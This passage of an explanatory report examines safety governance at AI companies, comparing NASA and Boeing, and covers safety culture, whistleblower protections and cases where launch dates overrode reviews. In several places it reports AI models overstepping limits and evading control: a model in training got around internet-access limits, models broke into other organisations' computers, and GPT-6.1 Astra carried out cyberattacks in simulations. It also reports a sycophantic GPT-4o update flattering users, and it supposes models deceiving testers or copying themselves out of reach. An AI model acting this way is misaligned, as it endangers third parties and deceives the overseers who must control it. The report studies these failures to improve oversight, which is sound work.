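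NASA had committed to launching a section of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004. The investigators concluded that holding to this date had influenced many decisions in the months before the flight, and might have affected how managers handled the foam strike. The shuttle's design requirements did not allow foam to hit the vehicle, but foam had hit it on earlier flights without disaster, and managers had come to treat the strikes as a maintenance problem. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for images of the wing, but managers did not obtain them.

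When NASA lost the shuttle Columbia in 2003, it already had a safety office that reported to the head of the agency. It had created the office after losing the shuttle Challenger in 1986. Kroll and colleagues recount that a few engineers had warned repeatedly against launching Challenger in the cold, and managers had gone ahead. The safety chief therefore had the senior reporting line that supporters of independence ask for. But the chief relied for information on safety staff who were funded by the shuttle programme, and the accident investigators judged that cost and schedule could easily influence the staff's work.

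The investigators recommended an independent technical authority that would own the shuttle's technical requirements and decide on every waiver (permission to fly without meeting a requirement). NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA created the authority and within a few years moved it into the engineering organisations of its field centres, where it remained separate from the programmes that ran the flights.

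The new arrangement had its clearest test in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer and chief safety officer both recommended against launching the second shuttle flight after the accident. They were worried about foam from another part of the fuel tank. Michael Griffin, the head of NASA, heard their reasons and decided to launch. The two officials accepted this, partly because the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. The flight returned safely. Independence had not given the safety staff a veto, but Griffin had to overrule them knowingly and in front of other people.

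It is hard to know whether the reorganisation made the shuttle safer. NASA flew 22 more missions after Columbia without losing one, but it had lost only two of its first 113. At that rate, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would have been about 68%. NASA also redesigned the fuel tank and began inspecting shuttles in orbit, so any improvement can't be credited to the reorganisation alone. The Columbia investigation is best read as a careful account of how pressure reached the safety staff, and its finding about their funding is the most useful part for AI companies.

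### Boeing's in-house certifiers

America's aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, lets some Boeing employees check designs on its behalf, although Boeing pays their salaries.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Kroll and colleagues report that business pressure had led Boeing to suppress many safety activities around a new MAX subsystem. Boeing argued to the regulator that the subsystem's record on a military tanker was sufficient evidence, although the MAX version differed in important ways.

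Congress then ordered a review by an expert panel, which reported in February 2024. The panel drew on documents, surveys and interviews. It found that Boeing had reorganised the management of its in-house certifiers, which reduced but did not remove managers' opportunities to interfere with them or retaliate. Managers could still affect certifiers' salaries and their ranking for furloughs (temporary lay-offs). The panel also found that senior managers and other staff saw the company's safety culture differently.

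The panel did not measure whether the reorganisation made aircraft safer, and it had no similar company to compare with Boeing. Its evidence covers what managers could do and what employees believed. Still, the case is a warning about partial reforms, because a company can change who supervises a checker's technical work but leave someone else in control of the checker's pay.

Boeing's certifiers also act on the regulator's behalf. They can refuse to approve a design, and they apply detailed rules that Boeing did not write alone. Nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic has this advantage. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) applies the company's own rules and advises the chief executive, who can decide without it.

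### What is different about AI?

NASA's technical authority could point to a written requirement that foam must not hit the shuttle. Most of AI has no equivalent requirement. Heron's makers chose their own limit of two filter failures in 1,000 attempts, and another company might reasonably have chosen one or ten. An independent safety chief would therefore spend less time enforcing standards and more time arguing about what they should be.

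The lack of settled safety standards helps the case for embedding safety staff, because people who know the model can argue better. But it probably strengthens the case for independence more, as long as the independent staff are good enough to be worth listening to. When a requirement is clear, a manager who wants to launch without meeting it has to ask for a waiver, which others can see. When the requirement is a matter of opinion, the manager only needs a more optimistic opinion, which a subordinate is likely to supply.

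That condition is difficult to meet. Banks can hire risk managers from a large profession, but few people can judge whether a test of deception in a frontier model is any good, and many of them want to do research. A separate department without computing power or interesting work would lose them, and would then depend on Heron's engineers to explain the results it was supposed to check. Computing power matters in the AI industry as money did in the shuttle programme. If a safety team has to ask the head of research for it, the team can end up with too little even if nobody orders a cut.

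The bank studies also measure losses to shareholders. A risk officer who prevents those losses benefits the owners, so the board has good reason to listen. An AI safety chief may have to ask the owners to accept a loss to protect other people, and an ordinary board may be no more sympathetic than the chief executive. Aebi and colleagues found that banks with more independent directors did no better in the crisis and did worse in some tests. They suggest that boards had pushed banks to maximise shareholders' wealth. Reporting directly to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), whose members must consider only the mission when they decide safety matters, should therefore be more useful to a safety chief than reporting directly to a typical corporate board.

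### Embedded staff with a second line

A company can combine the two arrangements. The bank Berg studied assigned each risk manager to particular branches, so a loan officer always dealt with the same person and they could build trust. But the risk managers worked together in one city, received a fixed salary and never met the borrowers. They usually decided within a day or two of first hearing about an application.

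Heron's makers could copy much of this. A safety researcher would sit with the training team and take daily direction from its leader, but the safety chief would set the researcher's pay, decide promotions and control a separate budget of computing power. The safety chief would report to the chief executive and meet the board's safety committee without other executives present. If the researcher and the team leader disagreed about the filter, either could escalate it, and the launch would wait until a named person had answered in writing.

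Adding a second reporting line to the organisation chart is not enough. Dodd-Frank required risk officers to have two reporting lines, but Balasubramanyan and colleagues could not detect a benefit. Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (2012) pointed out that JPMorgan Chase had a chief risk officer and a board risk committee when it lost $6 billion on a trading strategy in 2012. At Silicon Valley Bank, according to Kroll and colleagues, the risk department ran a stress test that showed how exposed the bank was to rising interest rates. It then changed the assumptions in its model. The bank collapsed about two and a half years later, after interest rates rose.

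Kroll and colleagues distinguish letting people raise a concern from agreeing beforehand that certain concerns will be decisive. OpenAI does the second for security alerts during training, when staff are expected to pause if they can't clear an alert within 30 minutes. A company could likewise agree to delay a launch if a model misses a test limit. A researcher would then only have to report a number, which takes less courage than telling a superior to delay.

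Colleagues may see an embedded person who also reports elsewhere as an informer. Berg discusses experiments in which people made less effort when they felt controlled, and another bank study in which loan officers exaggerated their personal assessments of borrowers in response to risk controls. Heron's engineers might stop mentioning half-formed worries to the safety researcher, and the company would lose the early information it embedded the researcher to get. Heron can limit this by telling everyone which matters the researcher must escalate and leaving the rest to the team.

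Too many escalations would also be a problem. The risk managers at the bank Berg studied had an implicit commitment to accept a certain share of applications, and they approved about 80% of those they reviewed. A quota like this would be a bad idea for dangerous capabilities, because several models in a row might deserve an objection. A deadline for answering each escalation would be better, because it limits the delay without limiting how often staff can object.

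OpenAI could adopt most of this without undoing its merger. Its safety staff could stay in research while someone outside research set their pay and computing budget, and the company could require that unresolved disagreements go to the SSC before a launch. Anthropic already sends staff criticism of its Risk Reports to the board, but only after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have decided. Sending it a week earlier would take almost no extra effort and would give directors time to ask questions while the answers could still change the decision.

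## What changes an organisation's safety culture, and what fails?

A company changes its safety culture mainly by changing how it treats people who slow things down. Training courses and checklists seem to do little unless managers also give staff time to use them and accept the delays that follow. The evidence comes mostly from interviews and accident investigations. Researchers have run very few controlled tests of culture programmes at technology companies and have barely studied frontier AI companies.

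Safety culture means the shared habits and expectations that decide whether people raise, hear and act on safety concerns. Companies with the same written procedure can have very different safety cultures. Suppose two companies adopt OpenAI's 30-minute rule on security alerts during training. At one, the engineer on duty pauses the run after 30 minutes, the alert turns out to be false, and the research lead thanks the engineer anyway. At the other, the last engineer who paused a run spent a week justifying the lost computing time, so when the 30 minutes are up, the engineer now on duty looks for a reason to call the alert false.

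Kroll and colleagues warned in July 2026 against treating culture as a tool. They call culture a "permitting frame", which allows a junior pilot to override a senior one in an emergency but doesn't make the override happen. They cite the sociologist Susan Silbey's observation that engineers often treat culture like an operating system they could install. A company that thinks this way may buy a training package and stop looking for trouble. Kroll and colleagues also discuss practices managers can use to help. But a practice that works at an airline may fail at an AI company whose leaders would never accept the delays it causes.

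### Measuring a culture

The cheapest way to measure safety culture is an anonymous survey that asks staff whether they feel able to raise a concern and whether anyone would act on it. The EU's Code of Practice lists such surveys and active use of reporting channels as signs of a healthy risk culture. An average score can hide a gap between managers and other staff like the one at Boeing, so a useful survey gives separate results for each rank and team. High scores are only indirect evidence of safety. Kroll and colleagues note that research on psychological safety, people's confidence that they can speak up or admit mistakes without punishment, has more often measured productivity and profit than safety.

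The number of reports that staff make is even easier to misread. Suppose Heron's makers have 200 safety problems in a year and staff report one in ten, while a rival has 50 problems and staff report six in ten. Heron's makers receive 20 reports and the rival 30, so the company with four times as many problems looks safer.

A company would do better to compare the reports with problems found in other ways. If an auditor finds ten faults, and engineers already knew about seven but had reported only two, that suggests a culture in which engineers often don't report the problems they know about.

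The most informative measures of safety culture are probably whether anyone fixed a reported problem, how long that took, and what job the person who raised it had two years later. Few people make serious objections, so one company will have only a handful of cases, each open to argument, but colleagues will still draw conclusions from them.

### What practitioners say about their work

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence. It reviews 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of people who build AI or work on its fairness, privacy, transparency or safety. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the studies, with an average of 27 participants each. Only two studies included a controlled experiment.

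In studies from before 2023, fairness tests and documentation usually depended on a few enthusiasts, while later studies describe dedicated jobs, regular procedures and internal policies. But more than 120 of the 161 papers mention that companies often give this work lower priority than building and releasing AI.

Deng and colleagues describe severely understaffed teams whose members take on work outside their formal roles, and identify the staffing shortage as a major cause of burnout. Product teams set the timetable, so evaluators often only have time for a superficial check. Leaders frequently push back when the work would cost money or delay a launch. Some practitioners fear that their reviews are turning into box-ticking, and others see colleagues choose better-resourced projects. These problems are worse at start-ups, because they are trying to survive and lack the dedicated teams that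 large companies have.

These complaints deserve some skepticism. People who do under-resourced work are likely to think it should get more resources, and few of the studies asked the executives who set the budgets. The 120 papers also aren't independent confirmations, since many researchers recruit from the same small profession. Still, the complaint is so consistent across years and countries that it is probably right. It is less certain to apply to frontier AI companies, because most of the studies cover older kinds of machine learning. Deng and colleagues expect different pressures inside OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, and call for research there.

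Two interview studies, both now dated, examined how practitioners gain influence. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 practitioners and found that the most common obstacles were a lack of accountability, misaligned incentives, and decision-makers who reacted only to outside pressure. The researchers presented early findings at a machine learning conference workshop, where participants recommended giving people at several levels of a company the ability to veto, coordinating internal and external pressure, and improving communication between levels.

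For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 American professionals at eight technology companies between February and July 2023. One participant's team had engineers, designers and product managers but no product of its own, and its job was to find products to work on. Teams like this had to rely on personal relationships and internal workshops to hear about new products. The product teams that accepted their help were often those whose members already cared about ethics, so help tended to go to the teams that needed it least.

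The professionals had more lasting influence when they got their checks into formal release procedures or built tools that other teams could reuse. To persuade a product team to change something, they argued that the change would satisfy a regulator or improve the product. Concerns that fit neither argument tend to lose, so Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics".

This strategy would miss some of the risks Heron could pose. If Heron hides failed steps from its users, the safety team can truthfully tell the product team that customers will hate it. But if Heron might help one user in ten million make a weapon, hardly any customers will complain, and the law may not clearly forbid the launch. The safety team then needs some authority of its own, because arguing from product quality doesn't help.

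Regulation also changes companies before it takes effect. Deng and colleagues found that the prospect of new rules led companies to write policies and hire staff. Employees can cite upcoming rules when they argue for safety work, and executives already take that argument seriously, although it works best for risks that lawmakers have noticed.

### Leaders' choices, pay and promotion

Employees judge what a chief executive cares about partly by what the executive gives up. Cancelling a launch is stronger evidence of a commitment to safety than giving a speech, because it is expensive and everyone in the company hears about it. In 2026 OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, paused training of its most advanced models and notified more than 100 institutions about rogue agents, according to The News International. Its staff probably learned more from these expensive choices than they would have from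 a new policy document.

Broken promises affect staff too. OpenAI's Superalignment team could easily check whether the company had kept its pledge to give them computing power. When Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, resigned in May 2024, he wrote that his team had been "struggling for compute", according to Lawfare, a publication on law and security. Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, reported that he also complained that the company's safety culture had suffered. OpenAI has since changed its safety leadership more than once, so this is weak evidence about the company today.

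OpenAI is not the only company with this problem. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote when he resigned in February 2026 that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) notes that he didn't specify why he was leaving. Leaders can also discourage bad news without meaning to. Kroll and colleagues recall that Meta's former chief operating officer called her conference room "Only Good News". Frances Haugen, a former employee, later testified that the company had systematically ignored internal findings about Instagram's effects on teenage girls. The room's name can't have caused that, but people bringing worrying results there would have noticed it.

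Pay and promotion influence even staff who never meet the chief executive. Suppose a Heron engineer finds a flaw that delays the launch by two weeks. If the promotion committee counts launches, the delay hurts the whole team's prospects. The committee could instead ask each candidate about a problem they raised or a release they held back, and treat a good answer as an achievement.

The best evidence that pay matters is still the study of salaried risk managers at a European bank. Evidence from AI work is thinner. Deng and colleagues cite studies of companies that made good documentation part of some people's performance targets, which kept them doing this laborious work. Earlier practitioners had done it voluntarily or not at all.

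Paying people to meet targets can also backfire. A company that paid for each concern raised would get many trivial concerns, and one that paid for a low number of incidents would encourage people to hide them. Managers who judge each case on its merits are harder to fool, but the scheme's fairness then depends on theirs.

### Training and checklists

Technical training addresses a common gap. In more than 120 of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, even people assigned to this work often lacked the expertise for it. In one study, many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to argue that their model was fair. In another, data scientists trusted charts they didn't fully understand and explained away their suspicions about a faulty model. Providing tools without training can therefore make a company more confident without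 making it safer.

Knowing how to run a test doesn't make anyone more willing to report a bad result. To address this, Kroll and colleagues cite research on team training, which can substantially improve safety when it helps people overcome hierarchy and develop a shared understanding of what a system is doing. Heron's makers could run a drill in which the most junior person on duty has to stop a training run while a vice president, briefed beforehand, argues against it. An online course with a quiz doesn't provide that practice. Deng and colleagues also describe people learning on the job from mentors and coworkers, which is probably how most habits, good and bad, spread.

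A checklist catches steps that skilled people forget under pressure. It also gives a junior person a polite reason to interrupt, since pointing at an unchecked box is easier than telling a superior to slow down. Pilots have used checklists for decades. Kroll and colleagues quote the saying that they are "written in blood", since many items exist only because of an accident.

AI companies were slow to adopt checklists. Deng and colleagues contrast earlier research, which found that fairness checklists were rarely part of daily work, with a 2024 study of practitioners who rewrote the items to fit their own products. Checklists suit known mistakes best. Anthropic has admitted that staff once accidentally switched off some safeguards through wrong settings. A line such as "confirm that the safeguards are on" could catch that mistake, but a checklist can't establish whether Heron is deceiving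 its testers.

A completed checklist can also protect a company more than it protects the public. Deng and colleagues cite legal research on American employers, who responded to vague laws against discrimination by creating personnel procedures. Courts then accepted the procedures as evidence of diligence, even when the employers' underlying practices had not changed. Similarly, a full set of signed forms might make an AI company look careful after an accident.

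### Reviewing incidents without blame

The person who made a mistake usually knows the most about it, and will say less if the company is looking for someone to punish. In a blame-free review, reviewers therefore ask what made the mistake easy to make and how to make it harder. Kroll and colleagues describe this as a habit of high-reliability organisations, which run dangerous operations with few accidents. They also treat small irregularities as warnings, even when these cause no harm.

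The software industry has its own version, called site reliability engineering, which keeps large online services running. After an outage, engineers write a postmortem explaining what happened. Many teams also have an error budget, an agreed amount of failure that they will tolerate. A service that promises to be available 99.9% of the time can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once it has used up those minutes, new features have to wait.

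Kroll and colleagues argue that the error budget works because executives commit to it beforehand. Executives can usually still override it, but they have to explain why in a postmortem. The method has a good record at companies where outages lose customers, which gives executives their own reason to honour the budget. An AI company whose failures harm strangers may face much less pressure to do so. An error budget also assumes that some failures are acceptable, which is reasonable for a slow website but not for an escaped model.

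A company can use the same approach before anything has gone wrong. In a "premortem", a team imagines that Heron's launch has ended in disaster and writes down the likely reasons, which lets people voice doubts without seeming disloyal. This is probably better than appointing a devil's advocate. Kroll and colleagues report that experiments with appointed dissenters found limited effects when the dissent was insincere or the rest of the group saw it as a formality.

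Blame-free reviews still need an exception for deliberate wrongdoing. Staff have to know what counts, and trust the company to apply the same standard when the person involved is inconvenient to it.

### Sharing risk reports and hiring from older industries

Anthropic shares its full Risk Reports with at least 200 employees so that someone can catch errors. Suppose each reader has a 1% chance of spotting a given error and speaking up. With 20 readers, the chance that at least one does is about 18%, and with 200 it is about 87%. The real gain from adding readers is smaller, because people in the same team miss the same things and each reader may assume that someone else will object. Nobody seems to have measured how many errors such readers catch. Anthropic could easily count the corrections they prompt, and publishing the number would give outsiders some idea of whether the practice works.

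Wide sharing also makes leaks more likely. After a leak, a company will want to cut the list of readers, and the people it removes may be the ones best placed to find mistakes.

Hiring from nuclear power or aviation brings in people who expect equipment and colleagues to fail and plan for it. They may also notice hazards that machine learning researchers overlook. Kroll and colleagues argue that people with different backgrounds see different failures, but say the link between diversity and safety needs more empirical study. They mention one study in which a sociologist was particularly valuable as a critic of safety claims.

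A nuclear engineer who joins an AI company no longer has the regulator, the licensing rules and the colleagues who would back a decision to stop. Kroll and colleagues note that nobody talks about "responsible civil engineering", because civil engineers already work under strong outside governance. A few newcomers can teach useful methods but can't bring that governance with them. Without the authority to insist on their methods when a launch is close, they could end up like the ethics teams that Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed, looking for a product team willing to listen.

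### Why David Robinson left OpenAI

David Robinson published an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026 explaining why he had just resigned from OpenAI. He had worked there for three and a half years and helped to draft its Preparedness Framework. He argued that better rules would not be enough.

The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* reports the former employee's view that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" and can't take enough care. He attributed this to the company's confidence that it can solve problems as they arise. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes his view that the moment needs a humility that doesn't come naturally to people who "succeeded through their extreme confidence".

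Robinson mainly criticised iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of releasing systems in steps. According to Globes' *בכיר נוסף עוזב את OpenAI ומזהיר*, he argued that learning by trial and error almost guarantees some failures, and that these become more serious as models become more capable. He cited the attack on Hugging Face in July and a later incident, after OpenAI had improved its security, in which a model in training got around limits on its internet access. Infobae's *Líder de seguridad de OpenAI renuncia y critica la cultura* (2026) reports that the monitoring system alerted staff but didn't shut the model down automatically, as it should have.

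He wanted AI companies to draw much more on safety expertise from other fields. Nuclear plants, for example, have backups so that one broken part or one human error doesn't cause a disaster. He also wanted new science that could show whether models will behave safely when nobody is watching, and he wanted it before anyone builds much more capable systems.

OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It also said it was expanding its work with outside evaluators and its real-time monitoring. The claim about slowing down is well supported, since OpenAI had just cancelled one model and paused the training of others. But Robinson's complaint was about ordinary weeks, and a company that stops for emergencies can still leave its staff no time to fix what causes them.

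Robinson said he could have stayed and fought for more staff and a different culture. According to Playtech's *Un lider OpenAI pleacă după 3 ani și jumătate*, he found that he and his colleagues were always too busy with current projects to make such large changes. This matches what Deng and colleagues found at other companies, and helps explain why a rushed culture is hard to change from inside.

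Some readers doubted Robinson's motives. 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) reports that online commenters wanted people who leave AI companies for reasons of conscience to disclose how much stock they hold. Robinson had also hired a public relations firm, though he insisted that the decision to speak out was his own. Neither point affects his examples, which came from OpenAI's own disclosures. A better reason for caution is that people who leave unhappy are more likely to write essays than their contented colleagues.

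Robinson is right about failures that nobody can undo. If Heron's filter leaks one dangerous answer in a thousand, its makers can learn from early users and fix it, but they may not get another attempt if Heron copies itself to computers they can't reach. Still, a company that gave up iterative deployment would need another source of evidence. Robinson's proposed new science would supply it, but nobody knows how long that would take.

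### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang around the time Robinson resigned. On 1 October the company told the news agency AFP that an investigation had confirmed that the three "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*.

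The researchers published their letter to OpenAI's oversight groups, including the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), on 8 October. They wrote that the firings, and the way OpenAI had talked about them, had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They asked the company to keep its promise to bring in outside assessors and to preserve its ability to monitor advanced models, which depends partly on reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works.

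The Indian Express (2026) quotes their separate accounts. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He added that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said the company had told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

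In the letter, the three also responded to some rumours, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They denied being the source of a news article about new OpenAI model designs that are harder to monitor. They said they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. Wang had once accidentally clicked on a sensitive email and told an executive about it.

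OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October that the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". They said the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and would remain "extremely forgiving" of mistakes made in good faith. They agreed with the researchers about the need to preserve monitoring.

Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not described the information or what the three did with it. According to 凤凰网, Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist until July, said at the time that safety researchers shouldn't have unlimited freedom to reveal technical secrets, but that the kind of information was crucial to judging whether the company had good reason to act. OpenAI may have fair reasons for its silence, since describing a secret can reveal it and former employees have some right to privacy.

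The letter claims that nearly 400 OpenAI employees signed a petition in July for an industry-wide slowdown, so if the company had wanted to punish people just for favouring caution, it could have punished many others. But signing a petition with hundreds of colleagues is much safer than being the person who keeps objecting to a particular design. The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed an agreement with METR in November, so this has not yet happened.

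The effect on the remaining staff doesn't depend entirely on who was right. A researcher who works with outside evaluators now knows that three colleagues lost their jobs over sensitive information, but not what they did, so the safest response for that researcher is to share less and ask fewer questions. OpenAI could reduce the damage without revealing secrets by publishing the rule the three broke, with an invented example. The SSC could also review the investigation and publish a short finding on whether safety concerns played any part, which would be more convincing than a statement from the executives who made the decision.

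### What protects staff who speak up?

Company policies and the law each give some protection to employees who raise concerns. CNBC's *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry* reports that a group of current and former OpenAI employees complained in a June 2024 open letter that the industry lacked whistleblower protections. The rules have changed since then.

| Rule | Whom it covers | Where a concern can go | What the company must do |
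|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Anthropic staff | An anonymous channel with a choice of recipients, including a director if the complaint is about the Responsible Scaling Officer | Update the board every quarter on all reports |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Any OpenAI employee | The company's Raising Concerns Policy | Investigate possible breaches and correct confirmed ones |
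| California's SB 53 | Staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a superior, or a colleague with power to investigate | Not retaliate; large developers must also run an anonymous channel and send the person monthly updates |
| EU AI Act and Whistleblower Directive | People who learn of breaches through their work | An internal channel, the authorities and, in limited circumstances, the public | Not retaliate, and justify any penalty it imposes on the person |

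The company policies are easier to use because an employee needs only a concern about the framework, not a legal case. Their weakness is that the company investigates itself and can rewrite the policy. Anthropic's policy is more specific about who receives a complaint, which matters most when the complaint is about the person in charge.

SB 53 goes further than many older whistleblower laws because it protects people who report a serious danger even if the company has broken no law. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk creates a specific and substantial danger. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. This puts a demanding burden of proof on the company, which has the documents. The European rules are similar in this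 respect, but a researcher in San Francisco would probably struggle to rely on them.

SB 53 would be less useful in a dispute like the one at OpenAI. Korbak's warnings to his superiors about monitoring might count as protected reports if he could show that he reasonably believed they concerned a catastrophic risk. His conversations with METR probably would not, because METR is neither a public authority nor part of OpenAI. Californian law therefore protects employees who object internally or go to the government much better than those who talk to outside evaluators, even though AI companies now invite evaluators in to find problems their own staff might miss. A company could fill this gap by giving staff a written list of what they may tell each evaluator and promising not to punish anyone who keeps to it.

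## What has happened when a review and a launch date collided?

In most of the clashes that became public before 2026, the company kept its launch date and shortened, skipped or overruled part of the review. Companies held models back more often in 2026. The clearest example is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI cancelled on 28 September, at most a few weeks before its planned launch. By then the companies had a new reason for caution, because their own models had broken into other organisations' computers.

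The evidence varies a lot in quality. Companies publish detailed accounts of some decisions, usually ones they are proud of or have already had to reverse. Most of the rest comes from staff who spoke to reporters anonymously, and such sources tend to be unhappy with how things went. The most reliable facts are those a company confirmed after someone else made them public.

### Shortened tests

For comparison, OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, spent about six months making it safer, and released it in March 2023.

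OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. It was the first major model the company had released since it adopted its Preparedness Framework. In July, The Washington Post reported that safety staff had felt pressured to finish the new tests in a single week, and that OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to launch. "We basically failed at the process," one person told the paper. A member of the Preparedness team said the timetable had been tight but the tests had been sufficient. A company spokesperson denied that OpenAI had cut corners.

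The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2024 that testing of GPT-4o lasted nine days, and that a later analysis, with fuller data, had found the model more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed. OpenAI's system card, published three months after the launch, rated the model's persuasiveness "medium", the highest level at which the framework then permitted release. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the model broke the rules. Both sides agree that OpenAI compressed the tests, which makes this one of the better-supported cases.

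In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to test new models, where they had once had months, according to eight people familiar with the testing. Some testers had less than a week with the reasoning model o3. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers found some of its dangerous abilities only two months into testing. A former employee complained that OpenAI was testing earlier versions of its models than the ones it released. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work faster, and that the versions it tested were basically identical to the ones it released.

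Automation is a fair answer for tests that people already know how to write. It helps less with abilities nobody has thought to look for, which may take weeks of experimenting to find. METR, an outside tester of o3, supported part of the complaint when it wrote that it had done its evaluation in a relatively short time and with simple tools. That statement counts for more than another anonymous one would because METR put its name to it.

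No company seems to publish how many days its testers get, so newer figures have to be worked out from dates. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI first determined that GPT-6 Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. It ran further evaluations, built and tested new safeguards, made its decision, and put the model on sale 27 days later, on 3 September. That is longer than some of o3's testers reportedly had, but much shorter than the six months for GPT-4, a far less dangerous model. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI must have begun testing Astra before 7 August.

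The British government's AI Security Institute published a study of GPT-6 Astra on 28 September, 25 days after release, when customers were already using the model. AFP's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026) reports that in simulations Astra spontaneously carried out cyberattacks at significantly higher rates than its predecessors, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model to date. In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to attack the surrounding systems 56% of the time, and Astra never did. Both results may be right, since the tests were different.

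### Skipped and eased reviews

Microsoft and OpenAI used to have a joint Deployment Safety Board, which had to approve major releases of their shared technology. In late 2022, Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 in its Bing search engine on users in India without the board's approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described this to The New York Times in June 2024. A Microsoft spokesman first denied that the test had used GPT-4, but the company later confirmed that it had.

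Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter who wrote a biography of Sam Altman, reported in 2025 that OpenAI's independent directors learned about the Indian test because an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting in which no executive had mentioned it. That winter, Hagey wrote, Altman had also told the directors that the joint board had approved three new GPT-4 features. When Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the paperwork, she found approval for only one. Toner later voted to dismiss Altman, so her account calls for some caution, but it concerns documents that other people could check.

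In the Indian case, the rule required approval before any launch. It failed because Microsoft could make the model available to users without the board knowing. An approval rule needs a technical or administrative step that stops a launch, such as a release system that won't send a model to customers until the approval is on file.

Google was open, at least internally, about changing its review. The New York Times reported in January 2023 that Google, alarmed by the success of ChatGPT, planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept and create a "green lane" to speed up reviews of AI products. Meta later went further and handed many of its product risk reviews to automated systems.

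In March 2023, two of the employees who reviewed Google's AI products recommended against releasing Bard, the chatbot Google built to compete with ChatGPT, because they thought it produced inaccurate and dangerous statements. People familiar with the process told The New York Times that Jen Gennai, who led the review group, removed the recommendation from their document and played down the risks. Gennai told the paper that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks to the list. Google released Bard in two countries on 21 March, labelled as an experiment.

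Gennai and the reviewers agree on the main point, that the people who examined the product advised against launching it and the company launched it in a limited form. It is less clear that she was wrong. Advocates of iterative deployment recommend small releases with warning labels, and Bard's early mistakes mostly embarrassed Google. But a company can also call a widely available release experimental. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, explained that the release was experimental, and published the card about three weeks later. By then anyone with a Google account could have been using the model for weeks.

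### The update that flattered users

OpenAI's best-documented mistake of this kind was an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. The company finished rolling it out on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later because it had made ChatGPT sycophantic, flattering people, feeding their anger and encouraging impulsive decisions. OpenAI published a long account on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

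According to that account, the update went through three kinds of check. It did well in automated tests. It also did well in a trial where a small share of users got the new version and OpenAI compared their reactions with everyone else's. Then experienced staff tried the model by hand, and some felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, so the testers couldn't back up their impression with a number. The company launched the update despite their doubts. It later called this the wrong decision, without naming the person who made it.

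The user trial was misleading. People like flattery, so the new version's habit of flattering them, which was the fault, raised its score. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that users in the trial had been more likely to come back to the new version every day.

OpenAI then committed to explicitly approving a model's behaviour before each launch. It would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence was indirect or a matter of judgement and user trials looked good. It also planned to let some users volunteer to try new versions early, and to give hands-on testing more weight.

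This is stronger evidence than most because OpenAI was admitting a mistake, but it still comes from the company itself, a week after users had noticed the mistake. OpenAI had released several earlier updates to GPT-4o's personality, and outsiders don't know whether testers had doubts about those too.

The promise was seriously tested 17 months later, when GPT-6.1 Astra failed on honesty and on staying within its instructions, faults that the new rules were supposed to catch. No public source links the two decisions, but a link is plausible.

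### GPT-6.1 Astra

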